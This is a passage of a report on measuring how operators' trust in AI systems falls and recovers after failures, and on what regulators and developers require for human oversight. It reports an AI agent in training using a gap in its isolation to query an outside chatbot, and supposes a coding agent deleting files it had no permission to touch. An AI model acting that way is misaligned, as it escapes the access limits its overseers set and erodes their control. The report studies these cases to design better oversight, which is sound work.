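As a final check, the evaluator can look up whether operators caught the real errors that audits or later outcomes reveal. Suppose operators catch 70% of planted errors but only eight of the first 20 real ones. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, but if the true catch rate for real errors were also 70%, operators would catch eight or fewer less than 1% of the time. The planted errors are then probably too easy, or the operators have learned to spot them.

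## Measuring how trust falls and recovers after a failure

Operators who learn of an error, whether planted or real, usually trust the system less for a while. This change has a known starting date, unlike gradual drift, so an evaluator who already asks operators for regular estimates can compare their answers from before and after it. Judging whether operators reacted too much or too little is harder. They may overlook a serious fault if they ignore a failure, or stop using a system that still works better than the alternative if their trust never recovers.

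### What to record

In a hypothetical hospital, software marks possible fractures and lung nodules on X-rays. Like the tool in the first section, it is right on 99% of fractures and 85% of nodules. One day it misses a badly broken hip. The table shows the operators' average estimate of how many of the next 100 outputs of each kind will be right.

| | Week before | Day after | 4 weeks after | 12 weeks after |
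|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures | 98 | 88 | 93 | 96 |
| Nodules | 85 | 80 | 84 | 85 |

Trust in the fracture marks fell by ten points. The evaluator can then calculate how much of that loss the operators have regained:

share recovered = (trust now − trust just after the failure) ÷ (trust before − trust just after)

These operators regained 50% of their lost trust after four weeks and 80% after 12, when they were still two points below where they started. The time to recover depends on what counts as recovered, so the evaluator should choose a threshold in advance.

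The level trust reaches matters more than the share recovered, because trust may have been too high or too low before the failure. These operators undertrusted the fracture marks by one point before the failure and by three points 12 weeks later. If the software had been right only 95% of the time, the same change in trust would have been an improvement, from three points of overtrust to one.

Trust in the nodule marks also fell, by five points, half as much as for fractures. That may have been reasonable if both functions use the same image-processing software, since a fault in it could affect both. But if the software missed the fracture because of a setting that applies only to bones, the operators had no reason to lower their estimate for nodules. The evaluator therefore needs to know what caused the failure, and what operators knew about it at the time, before calling the drop in trust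 for nodules a mistake.

An average recovery time can leave out operators whose trust doesn't recover. Suppose 12 of 20 operators return to their old level of trust in an average of three weeks, and the other eight still haven't when the study ends in week 12. Reporting only the three-week average would make the team's recovery look much faster than it was. It is better to report that 12 of the 20 recovered within 12 weeks.

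Reliance needs to be measured separately from trust, both before and after a failure, because it may hardly change when trust falls. In one experiment, people kept relying on an automated engine monitor even after a simulated catastrophic failure. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues measured trust, behaviour and perceived reliability in a simulated X-ray task with support that was first perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. The third phase is needed to measure recovery.

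### How much one failure should change trust

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging the fall. The second section gave a formula for an unbroken run of successes, seen by someone who starts out thinking every reliability equally likely (a *uniform prior*). With failures counted too, and if the system's reliability is constant, such an operator should expect the next output to be right with probability

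(right outputs so far + 1) ÷ (all outputs so far + 2)

After 500 right outputs and no wrong ones, this is 501 ÷ 502, or 99.8%. One failure lowers it to 501 ÷ 503, or 99.6%, which doubles the expected failure rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. An operator asked about the next 100 outputs could reasonably give the same answer before and after the failure, which is another reason to ask about the next 10,000.

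Recovery should then be slow, because the expected failure rate returns to its old level only after another 501 correct outputs, or about ten working days for an operator who handles 50 cases a day. A failure should also often affect trust much more than a success does. After 500 correct outputs, one more raises the expected reliability by about 0.0004 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by about 0.2 points, 501 times as much. So if trust falls quickly and rises slowly, that alone is not evidence of bias.

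An operator who has more information about the AI's reliability should react less to a single failure. Suppose the organisation has audited 50,000 cases and told its operators that the AI got 100 wrong. One more error raises the expected failure rate only from 0.202% to 0.204%. An operator whose trust then drops sharply is overreacting, unless the failure suggests that the audit no longer applies.

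A large fall in trust and a quick recovery can both be correct, for example after a system update. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance that last night's update broke the system. The operator expects a broken system to fail 10% of the time and a working one to fail 0.2% of the time, as before, so the overall expected failure rate is about 0.3%. If the first output after the update is wrong, the chance that the update broke the system rises to 34%, and the expected failure rate rises to 3.5%, almost 12 times what it was. If the next 50 outputs are right, the expected rate drops back to about 0.2%, because a broken system would rarely get 50 in a row right.

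A failure of a new kind can justify a large fall in trust for the same reason, since it supports an explanation that had seemed unlikely. If a coding agent completes 500 tasks and then deletes files it had no permission to touch, its user learns that the permissions don't reliably restrict the agent and has reason to worry about every task that depends on them. Operators should also check more often after a failure that does more damage than they had thought possible, even if failures are no more likely than before.

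The simple formula never discounts old evidence, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that after 500 right outputs the system breaks and is right only half the time. After another 50 cases, 25 of them wrong, the formula still gives an expected reliability of 95%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate from the learning rule in the third section would have fallen to around 50%. But that rule also lowers the estimate too much after a single chance error in a stable system. How fast trust should change therefore depends on how often the system changes, and an evaluator should decide the right speed from the record of updates and audits before judging the operators.

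### Pump faults and a time-series model

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe an early experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) on trust after failures. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust had risen mildly while the pump worked, and it fell sharply after each fault.

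Lee and Moray modelled the ratings as a *time series*, in which each value depends partly on the one before. In simplified form, the model is:

trust now = constant + *φ* × previous trust + *b* × plant output − *c* × fault + chance

The fault term is 1 on a trial with a fault and 0 otherwise. Output has its own term, so the model can separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the poor output it causes. *φ* (phi) describes how much trust carries over from one trial to the next, and therefore how quickly it recovers. If *φ* is 0.8 and the plant then runs normally, a loss of 3 points shrinks to 2.4 after one trial, 1.9 after two and about 1 after five. Trust recovers half the loss in about three trials, compared with between 13 and 14 if *φ* is 0.95.

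An evaluator can fit such a model to operators' regular estimates and summarise their recovery in one number. However, the model assumes that a fault lowers trust by the same amount on the second day as in the second year. It also assumes that trust always returns to its old level if the system performs as it did before, so it can't describe an operator whose trust never fully recovers.

### Single successes and failures

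Yang and colleagues measured how much trust changes after each output when failures are common. In their experiment, 75 people looked at 150 pictures. Then, in each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they could change their answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

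| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust two to four times as much as a success raised it. The researchers regard this as further evidence that failures have a stronger effect, but if ratings work like probability estimates, an unbiased learner would show roughly the same asymmetry. Such a learner moves its rating a fixed fraction of the way toward 0 after a failure and toward 100 after a success. When trust is 75, those distances are 75 and 25 points, so the fall is three times as large as the rise.

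Better evidence of bias comes from people who had the right answer at first and then received wrong advice. Their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Part of the difference may instead be because people followed the aid when they trusted it more, and so had more trust to lose. Correct advice also raised trust more when people had been wrong themselves (1.9 points) than when they had already been right (1.2).

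At work, outcome bias would make operators too forgiving of errors they catch. A team that catches most of a system's errors could keep trusting it even as those errors become more frequent, because few of them cause harm. The evaluator should record whether each failure did harm and whether the operator had followed the system or overridden it.

### Three types of people

Averages like these can describe almost nobody. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, fitted a separate model to each person. It keeps two running totals, *S* for successes and *F* for failures:

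trust = *S* ÷ (*S* + *F*)

Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to *S*, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to *F*. If both totals start at 1 and both weights are 1, this is the Bayesian formula above. Different starting totals and weights can represent people who start out optimistic or who take failures more seriously. As the totals grow, each new output changes trust less, so a failure has much less effect after long experience than at the start.

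If the system is right with probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*r* *w*ₛ ÷ [*r* *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f]

This equals *r* only if the two weights are the same. Guo and Yang found that most people gave failures more weight. With their illustrative weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time would settle at 78%. More experience would not correct this, but an organisation could by telling operators the audited figure.

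The data came from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones over 100 trials and rated their trust after each trial. The drones' threat alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The model used a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, along with the other participants' data, to predict the rest, with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100. A version of Lee and Moray's model, adapted to use only the drones' performance, had a typical error of about 10 points. The new model's error fell to about 6 points with a rating every second trial and rose to 8.5 with one every 25 trials. An evaluator could therefore ask for ratings much less often and lose only a little accuracy, at least while the system's reliability is constant, as the model assumes.

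Guo and Yang grouped the participants by how well the model predicted their ratings and how high those ratings were. *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust in line with the drones' performance and then settled. *Oscillators* had trust that kept rising and falling. *Disbelievers* reported very low trust throughout, and four of the 39 participants did so almost all the time. "Bayesian" is a loose name, because anyone who gives failures extra weight departs from the standard Bayesian calculation. "Oscillator" partly means a person whose ratings the model couldn't predict, which could include someone distracted or careless with the slider.

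*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types when a robot recommended a series of actions. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and had expected less of the robot. Oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. In another experiment, disbelievers were the least likely to follow an automated threat detector blindly, and a model could predict a person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. That accuracy should be judged against how common the types are, because if 70% of people were of one type, always guessing that type would do equally well.

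Some people's trust may also hardly respond to anything. Researchers who compared several learning models on the ship experiments in the third section could identify a clearly best model for 83% of participants. For 7% to 47% of those participants, depending on the condition, that model included no learning.

These differences affect how an evaluator should read the recovery measures. A disbeliever has little trust to lose, so a small fall after a failure could look like resilience. An oscillator may seem to recover within a day and lose trust again the next. An evaluator can recognise both patterns by collecting several estimates from each operator before the failure.

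### A malfunction in simulated driving

Two driving-simulator experiments measured trust before and after a single malfunction. In the first, 31 people rode in a car that overtook other vehicles automatically on a motorway, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the automation malfunctioned halfway through. The car gave a warning, slowed and stopped at the side of the road, and the participant drove manually until the automation was available again.

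| | Before the malfunction | Just after | One measurement later | End of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| No malfunction (15 people) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |

Trust was back to its earlier level by the next measurement, and by the end of the drive people had regained 148% of the trust they lost after the malfunction. The figure exceeds 100% because trust was rising anyway as people got used to the car, not because the malfunction helped. The recovery should therefore be compared with the change in trust among people who had no malfunction. From just before the malfunction to the end of the drive, trust rose by 0.30 points among people who experienced it and by 0.39 points among those who didn't.

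The two groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the malfunction had no long-term effect. But with so few participants, the data are also compatible with a lasting loss of more than 0.4 points, about two-thirds of the original fall. It is unclear whether trust should have recovered so fast. A real car that had to stop at the roadside once every 23 miles, the length of the whole drive, would be dangerously unreliable, but participants knew they were in a simulator, and the malfunction hurt nobody.

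The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether a warning beforehand keeps trust from falling after a malfunction. Some participants learned that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and practised with a malfunction and the safe stop that follows. When another malfunction came, their average trust barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. The preparation did not significantly lower trust at the start. The experiment can't show whether the explanation or the practice made the difference, because the prepared group received both.

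Real systems often fail more than once. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. After a first puzzle without errors, average trust was 6.66 out of 7. The first failure lowered trust to 5.69, and the next two changed it little.

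The robot failed in the same way each time for 18 participants and in three different ways for the other 36. The paper's abstract reports that repeated failures of one type reduced trust less, but that difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in how intelligent people thought the robot was after the second failure. With 18 people in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Varied failures might do more damage because they suggest that the whole system is unreliable, not just one part of it.

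### When the system gets better

The colour experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that trust may not return by itself after an organisation fixes a fault. Trust rose in an aid that started at 70% reliability, but not in one that started at 50%. According to an account of the research on a Dalhousie University blog, trust in the second aid fell throughout the 300 trials, even after the aid had become perfect.

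The changes in trust that Yang and colleagues measured offer a partial explanation. On average, a success raised trust by about 1.6 points and a failure lowered it by about 4.3, so trust would stay level if the aid were right about 73% of the time. An aid that starts out right 50% of the time would lose trust for a long time before regaining any. That fits the early trials but not the last ones, when the aid made no mistakes.

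The Dalhousie account suggests that participants learned early that the aid wasn't worth considering and stopped paying attention to it. Since nobody told them which answers were correct, they had no easy way to find out that it had improved. The same could happen to operators who override a system by habit. They would notice that an update had fixed it only if they learned whether its recommendations were correct, including the ones they rejected.

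Feedback helped less than this explanation would suggest. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the task with 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every trial. Trust no longer fell, but it didn't follow reliability either, staying about level whether the aid improved from 50% to 100% or declined from 100% to 50%. People whose aid started at 100% trusted it more throughout, so first impressions seem to have lasted through 300 rounds of feedback. The statistical test appears to have counted repeated ratings from one person as independent, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

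Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, and Holland and Neyedli conclude that people were relying on it throughout. This doesn't show that participants noticed the changes in the aid's accuracy, because someone who accepts 80% of the advice regardless of its quality will become more accurate when the advice improves.

Rittenberg and colleagues recommend that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough. If operators have already used a poor version, the evaluator should measure trust before and after the fix. If trust doesn't rise, the organisation can show operators the audited error rates of the old and new versions and then ask for their estimates again.

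### Apologies and explanations

Researchers have also tried to restore trust with apologies and explanations, an approach called *trust repair*. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people do two construction tasks with a four-legged robot. After a failure, the robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. Most of the gain was in ratings of interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly.

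An apology can also raise trust without any evidence that the machine has improved. In the puzzle experiment, the robot sometimes announced what had gone wrong and, where necessary, corrected it. At other times it said only that something might have gone wrong, apologised and left any repair to the participant. Both responses led to higher trust than silence after planning and gripping errors, and Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

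The objection to trust repair is that restoring trust without fixing the fault makes calibration worse. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. Operators expect it to be right 97% of the time before a failure and 91% after it, and an apology raises their estimate to 96%. By the formula above, they recovered 83% of the lost trust. But the failure had reduced their overtrust from seven percentage points to one, and the apology increased it to six. Promises carry a further risk. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which trust fell more after a robot's second failure if the robot had promised to do better after the first than if it had not responded.

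An explanation is useful when it tells the operator something true about what the system will do next. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping someone out of the building. Half the players saw the message "I'm busy", and the other half saw the real reason. Trust on a ten-point scale fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end, the first group's trust had risen to 6.21, recovering about half of the loss, and the second group's had risen to 7.89, recovering nearly all of it. The robot had done the right thing, and the explanation corrected the false impression that it was unwilling to help.

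The same experiment shows why the timing of measurements matters. The players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. The two falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the one without the explanation was statistically significant. An evaluator with only these before and after scores would have missed the sharp drop in the middle and most of the explanation's benefit.

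### A study of real failures

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the failures in them had few consequences for participants. At work, an operator may have to explain a failure to a patient, read about it in the news and go on using the system for years. Professionals may also regain trust in ways that a short experiment doesn't allow. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research on logistics professionals whose trust in an AI planning system grew even though it kept making mistakes, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them.

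The Allegheny County records in the third section show how call workers acted while a fault caused wrong scores to appear. To study recovery, an evaluator would also need the workers' beliefs before and after they learned of the fault, and their decisions in the following months. The evaluator can't collect the earlier beliefs afterwards, so has to start collecting monthly estimates before anything goes wrong.

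After a failure, the evaluator should ask operators for new estimates within a day and again after one, four and 12 weeks. The questions should cover the function that failed, one that shares software with it and one that doesn't. Each operator should also say how they learned of the failure and what they believe caused it. Meanwhile, experts should check a fresh sample of cases, because the failure may be the first sign that the error rate has risen.

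Comparing the affected site with others that use the same system helps separate the effect of the failure from other changes. Suppose that operators at the affected hospital accepted 80% of wrong recommendations before the failure and 55% afterwards, while acceptance at other hospitals fell from 80% to 75%. The failure then accounts for about 20 percentage points of the fall at the affected hospital. Suppose also that acceptance of right recommendations fell from 99% to 93% at the affected hospital and from 99% to 98% elsewhere, a difference of five points. Out of 2,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, operators would catch 20 more errors and override 95 more right recommendations because of the failure. If accepting a wrong recommendation is five times as harmful as overriding a right one, the benefit and the harm almost cancel out.

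The comparison doesn't work if operators elsewhere hear about the failure and become more careful too, so the evaluator has to ask them whether they have. A failure at one hospital is also a single event, however many operators work there, so something else that happened that week could explain the change. Only a series of failures at different sites can make that unlikely.

After a dangerous fault, an organisation can tell all operators what happened and what to do, and randomly choose which teams also learn the cause and the audited error rate. Hiding the fault itself from a comparison group would be unethical. If the teams given the extra information then estimate the system's reliability more accurately than the others, the information helped. Planting errors at random times over the following months would show whether the failure also made operators better at catching mistakes, and how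 long any improvement lasted.

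## What regulators and developers already require before release

Laws and company policies often require people to oversee a high-risk AI system. Many of these rules only require an organisation to choose suitable people, train them and give them a way to override the system. They don't require it to measure how many of the system's errors those people catch. When regulators ask for tests with users, the tests mostly take place before release, when nobody has months of experience with the system.

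### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It places duties on *providers*, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on *deployers*, which use it. Confusingly, the Act calls these organisations "operators" and the people who supervise the system "natural persons".

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the amended text of the Act's rules on human oversight, requires providers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. These people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls *automation bias*. An operator who is aware of automation bias could still approve every output without reading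 it, and the Act sets no test for over-reliance. It doesn't specify what share of the system's errors operators must catch, how many people to study or when to check again.

Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%. But two people are likely to be fooled by the same lookalikes, so the true figure could be much closer to 40%, and only a test could show how much the second checker helps.

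Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. Workload is an example of context. The radiologist in the first section stopped opening scans marked clear when the list doubled, and the hospital controls the length of that list, not the software company.

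The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system by following the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A very low catch rate might be such a reason, but Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure the catch rate, and a deployer that never does won't discover that it is low.

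Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is short for studying drift. If a deployer deleted each log after six months, by the end of month 7 it would have no logs from month 1 to compare with later ones. The article doesn't require the logs to include the operator's decisions, which are needed to calculate reliance.

Under Article 72, providers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its life and use the data to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so a provider could reasonably conclude that it should check whether that oversight still works. But the European Commission's *Article 72* mentions only the performance of AI systems, not that of the people overseeing them. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with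 a template for providers' monitoring plans. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission previously had to adopt a binding template. The new template could recommend measuring operators but could not require providers to do so.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Those standards could include a test of oversight.

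The amendments didn't change the date for Article 72. The chapter containing it applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so Article 72 will probably have little practical effect before then.

A system released before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so many systems already in use may stay outside them for much longer. For example, a private company could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14 or 26, even if its recruiters gradually stopped checking the results. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

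### User tests for medical devices

In guidance from 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends *human-factors validation* for devices that could seriously harm someone if used wrongly. The manufacturer gives the finished device to at least 15 people from each group of users, such as doctors or nurses, and watches them carry out critical tasks in realistic conditions. The guidance sets no pass mark. For each mistake or near miss, the manufacturer has to find the cause and decide whether to change the design, the instructions or the training.

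The figure of 15 comes from research on finding faults in an interface. In one study, groups of 15 users found 97% of the known problems on average, and the least successful group found 90%. A group that size is much too small to measure how often users catch an AI's errors. If 12 of 15 people catch a planted error, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. Even if all 15 catch it, as many as 18% of users might miss it.

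These tests also usually take place before anyone has used the device at work. They can reveal that a warning is too small to read, but not that users will stop reading it within six months. The FDA recommends further testing when a manufacturer changes a device in ways that affect its use, but a change in users' habits doesn't trigger a new test.

For software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, the FDA also recommends *reader studies*, in which clinicians interpret images with and without the software. These studies measure how accurate people's decisions are when they use the software, which a test of the software alone does not. The manufacturer usually aims to show that readers do better with the software, so the benchmark is their accuracy without it rather than a fixed catch rate. But disease is often far more common in the study images than in ordinary work, which can make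 readers more alert than usual. An average improvement can also hide new mistakes, as it did in month 6 of the hypothetical example.

The FDA has paid increasing attention to how people and AI perform together. Principles it published with Canadian and British regulators in 2021 call for a focus on the "human-AI team". Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommended plans for monitoring AI devices after release, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in practice. Neither the principles nor the request for comments set a minimum share of AI errors that users must catch.

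### Cars that monitor their drivers

Car regulators instead require the car to monitor the driver. United Nations Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024 in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It covers *driver control assistance systems*, the kind of partial automation that the Volvo and Tesla studies examined. The car must detect when the driver is no longer paying attention, for example by tracking their eyes. It must warn a driver who has looked away for about five seconds, strengthen the warning if the driver doesn't respond, and eventually stop. Manufacturers must also monitor safety-critical events while the systems are in use and report them to the authorities.

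The regulation therefore sets a numerical limit on inattention, which the AI Act's oversight rules lack, but the limit applies to the car's warning. A driver can keep looking at the road and still not notice the car drifting out of its lane. In the Tesla study, drivers became quicker at ending reminders without becoming quicker to put a hand on the wheel. Counts of warnings and serious events also leave out mistakes that drivers missed but happened to do no harm.

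The IIHS, which ran the Volvo study with MIT, rates similar safeguards, although no law requires carmakers to earn a good rating. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. It tested whether each car detected a driver looking away or taking their hands off the wheel, and how quickly and insistently it responded. For a good score on reminders, the car had to use at least two kinds of alert, such as a message and a sound, within ten seconds. The tests assess these safeguards, but only a study of ordinary drivers can establish whether they keep drivers attentive after a month of driving.

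### Autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires adequate training for operators and an interface they can readily understand. The department must test a weapon in realistic conditions before fielding it, and senior officials must approve some types both before development and before fielding. If the weapon later changes, testers must check it again.

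The directive doesn't define how much judgement is appropriate or how to measure it. Testers could put operators through a realistic exercise and record how often they stop a wrong attack, but the directive doesn't set the number of operators to test or a minimum success rate. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a system that intercepts incoming missiles within seconds leaves operators much less time for judgement than one that chooses targets over several hours. But without a stated minimum for each weapon, testers can't easily tell whether its operators have passed.

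| Rule or rating | What someone has to measure | How many people | Numerical threshold | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's performance and compliance | Not specified | None for operators | Monitoring of the system |
| FDA user testing | Mistakes in critical tasks | At least 15 per user group | None | Repeated after some design changes |
| FDA reader studies | Clinicians' accuracy with and without software | Varies | Usually better than without the software | No routine repeat |
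| UN Regulation No. 171 | Whether the car detects and warns an inattentive driver | Not specified | Warning after about five seconds of looking away | Reports of safety-critical events |
| IIHS ratings | How the car responds to an inattentive driver | No sample of ordinary drivers | Time limits for alerts | No test of drivers' habits |
| Directive 3000.09 | Whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions | Not specified | None for operators | Repeated after changes |

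Airport security goes further than any of these by using threat image projection to test individual screeners on planted threats for as long as they do the job.

### OpenAI's reviews

AI companies also set their own conditions for release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides work with a model into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by staff, and release to outside users. A model has to pass a safety review, which assesses both the model and its safeguards, before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

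Before letting staff use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of earlier work by Codex, the company's coding agent. Before public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and simulated attacks, and reviews alerts raised while staff used the model. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. The report doesn't describe any test of how well people supervise the model, or specify how many supervisors to study or what catch rate they should reach. OpenAI may run such tests without publishing them.

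The company also wants to support its decisions with *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes these as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. But full safety cases are still a goal, which the paper calls "an aspirational north star". If a safety case relied on a person to stop a dangerous action, evidence about the model alone would not be enough to support it.

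Some of OpenAI's safeguards rely on people. The company normally expects staff who use Codex to turn on a feature that identifies potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a model that works on long tasks. After the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered, the company paused access to it and added a monitor that can interrupt a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alert was false.

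OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay tested the monitor but not the user's decision about whether to let a paused session continue. If a monitor paused 90% of harmful sessions but users wrongly let half of those continue, only 45% would be stopped.

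In September 2026, an agent in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work two and a half hours after that. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it doesn't shorten the time a person takes to decide to give that order. For unauthorised internet access, the company has removed that delay: the monitoring system stops the work automatically and calls security staff.

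OpenAI had already set a time limit for some staff decisions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, which covers changes announced in August 2026, a process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This is a sensible default because an overworked or uncertain reviewer causes a pause instead of letting the model continue. But the limit doesn't test judgement, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert within a minute would always meet it. The September work continued for much longer than 30 minutes after the alert. The rule may not have covered that work, staff may have dismissed the alert at first, or the process may have failed to stop on time.

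Outside checks also focus on the technology. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI invites four organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The methods in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) are standard tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, all of which measure the model. Other developers' policies have a similar focus. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists commitments to test models thoroughly and at set times, and to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate safeguards are in place.

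Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command shows that a developer can measure human oversight on a large scale. But it was not a test that human reviewers had to pass before release.

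## Setting a deployment gate

A deployment gate for human oversight works only if the organisation commits in advance to act on the result, which means setting the threshold before anyone sees the data and stating what will happen if operators fall short. The test also has to measure something with a known link to harm, collect enough data to distinguish good performance from luck, and be hard to game. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to name what a human check is for and decide beforehand what observation would show that it works.

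### From harm to a threshold

Suppose a hospital group wants software to mark scans as clear or suspicious, with one of its 200 operators confirming each result. Together, the operators would handle 200,000 scans a month, and audits show the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

errors that reach patients = cases × error rate × (1 − operators' catch rate)

The group's present procedure lets through about 20 comparable errors a month, and the group decides that the new one must not let through more. The software would make 200 errors a month, so operators have to catch at least 90% of them. They would have to catch only half if the software made 40 errors a month (one in 5,000 cases), but 99% if it made 2,000 (one in 100). A threshold for operators therefore holds only for a particular error rate, and the group has to recalculate it when that rate changes.

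*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that such thresholds are hard to set when there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Comparing the system with the current procedure gives people a figure to debate, though it doesn't settle whether 20 errors a month are acceptable. The comparison can also stop a gate from doing harm. In month 6 of the report's running example, operators caught only 20% of the system's errors, which would fail almost any gate. Yet they made 99 mistakes in 2,000 cases, and would have made 220 without the system. If all mistakes were equally bad, returning the operators to unaided work would have more than doubled the harm.

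The gate also needs a limit on needless rejections, because an operator who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in AI models that check other models' work. With a detailed record of how the work was done, the checkers went from missing 1.4% of flawed items to missing none, but their false alarms on correct items rose from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms. The hospital group decides that operators may reject at most 2% of correct results, or about 4,000 a month, because its staff can't recheck more than that.

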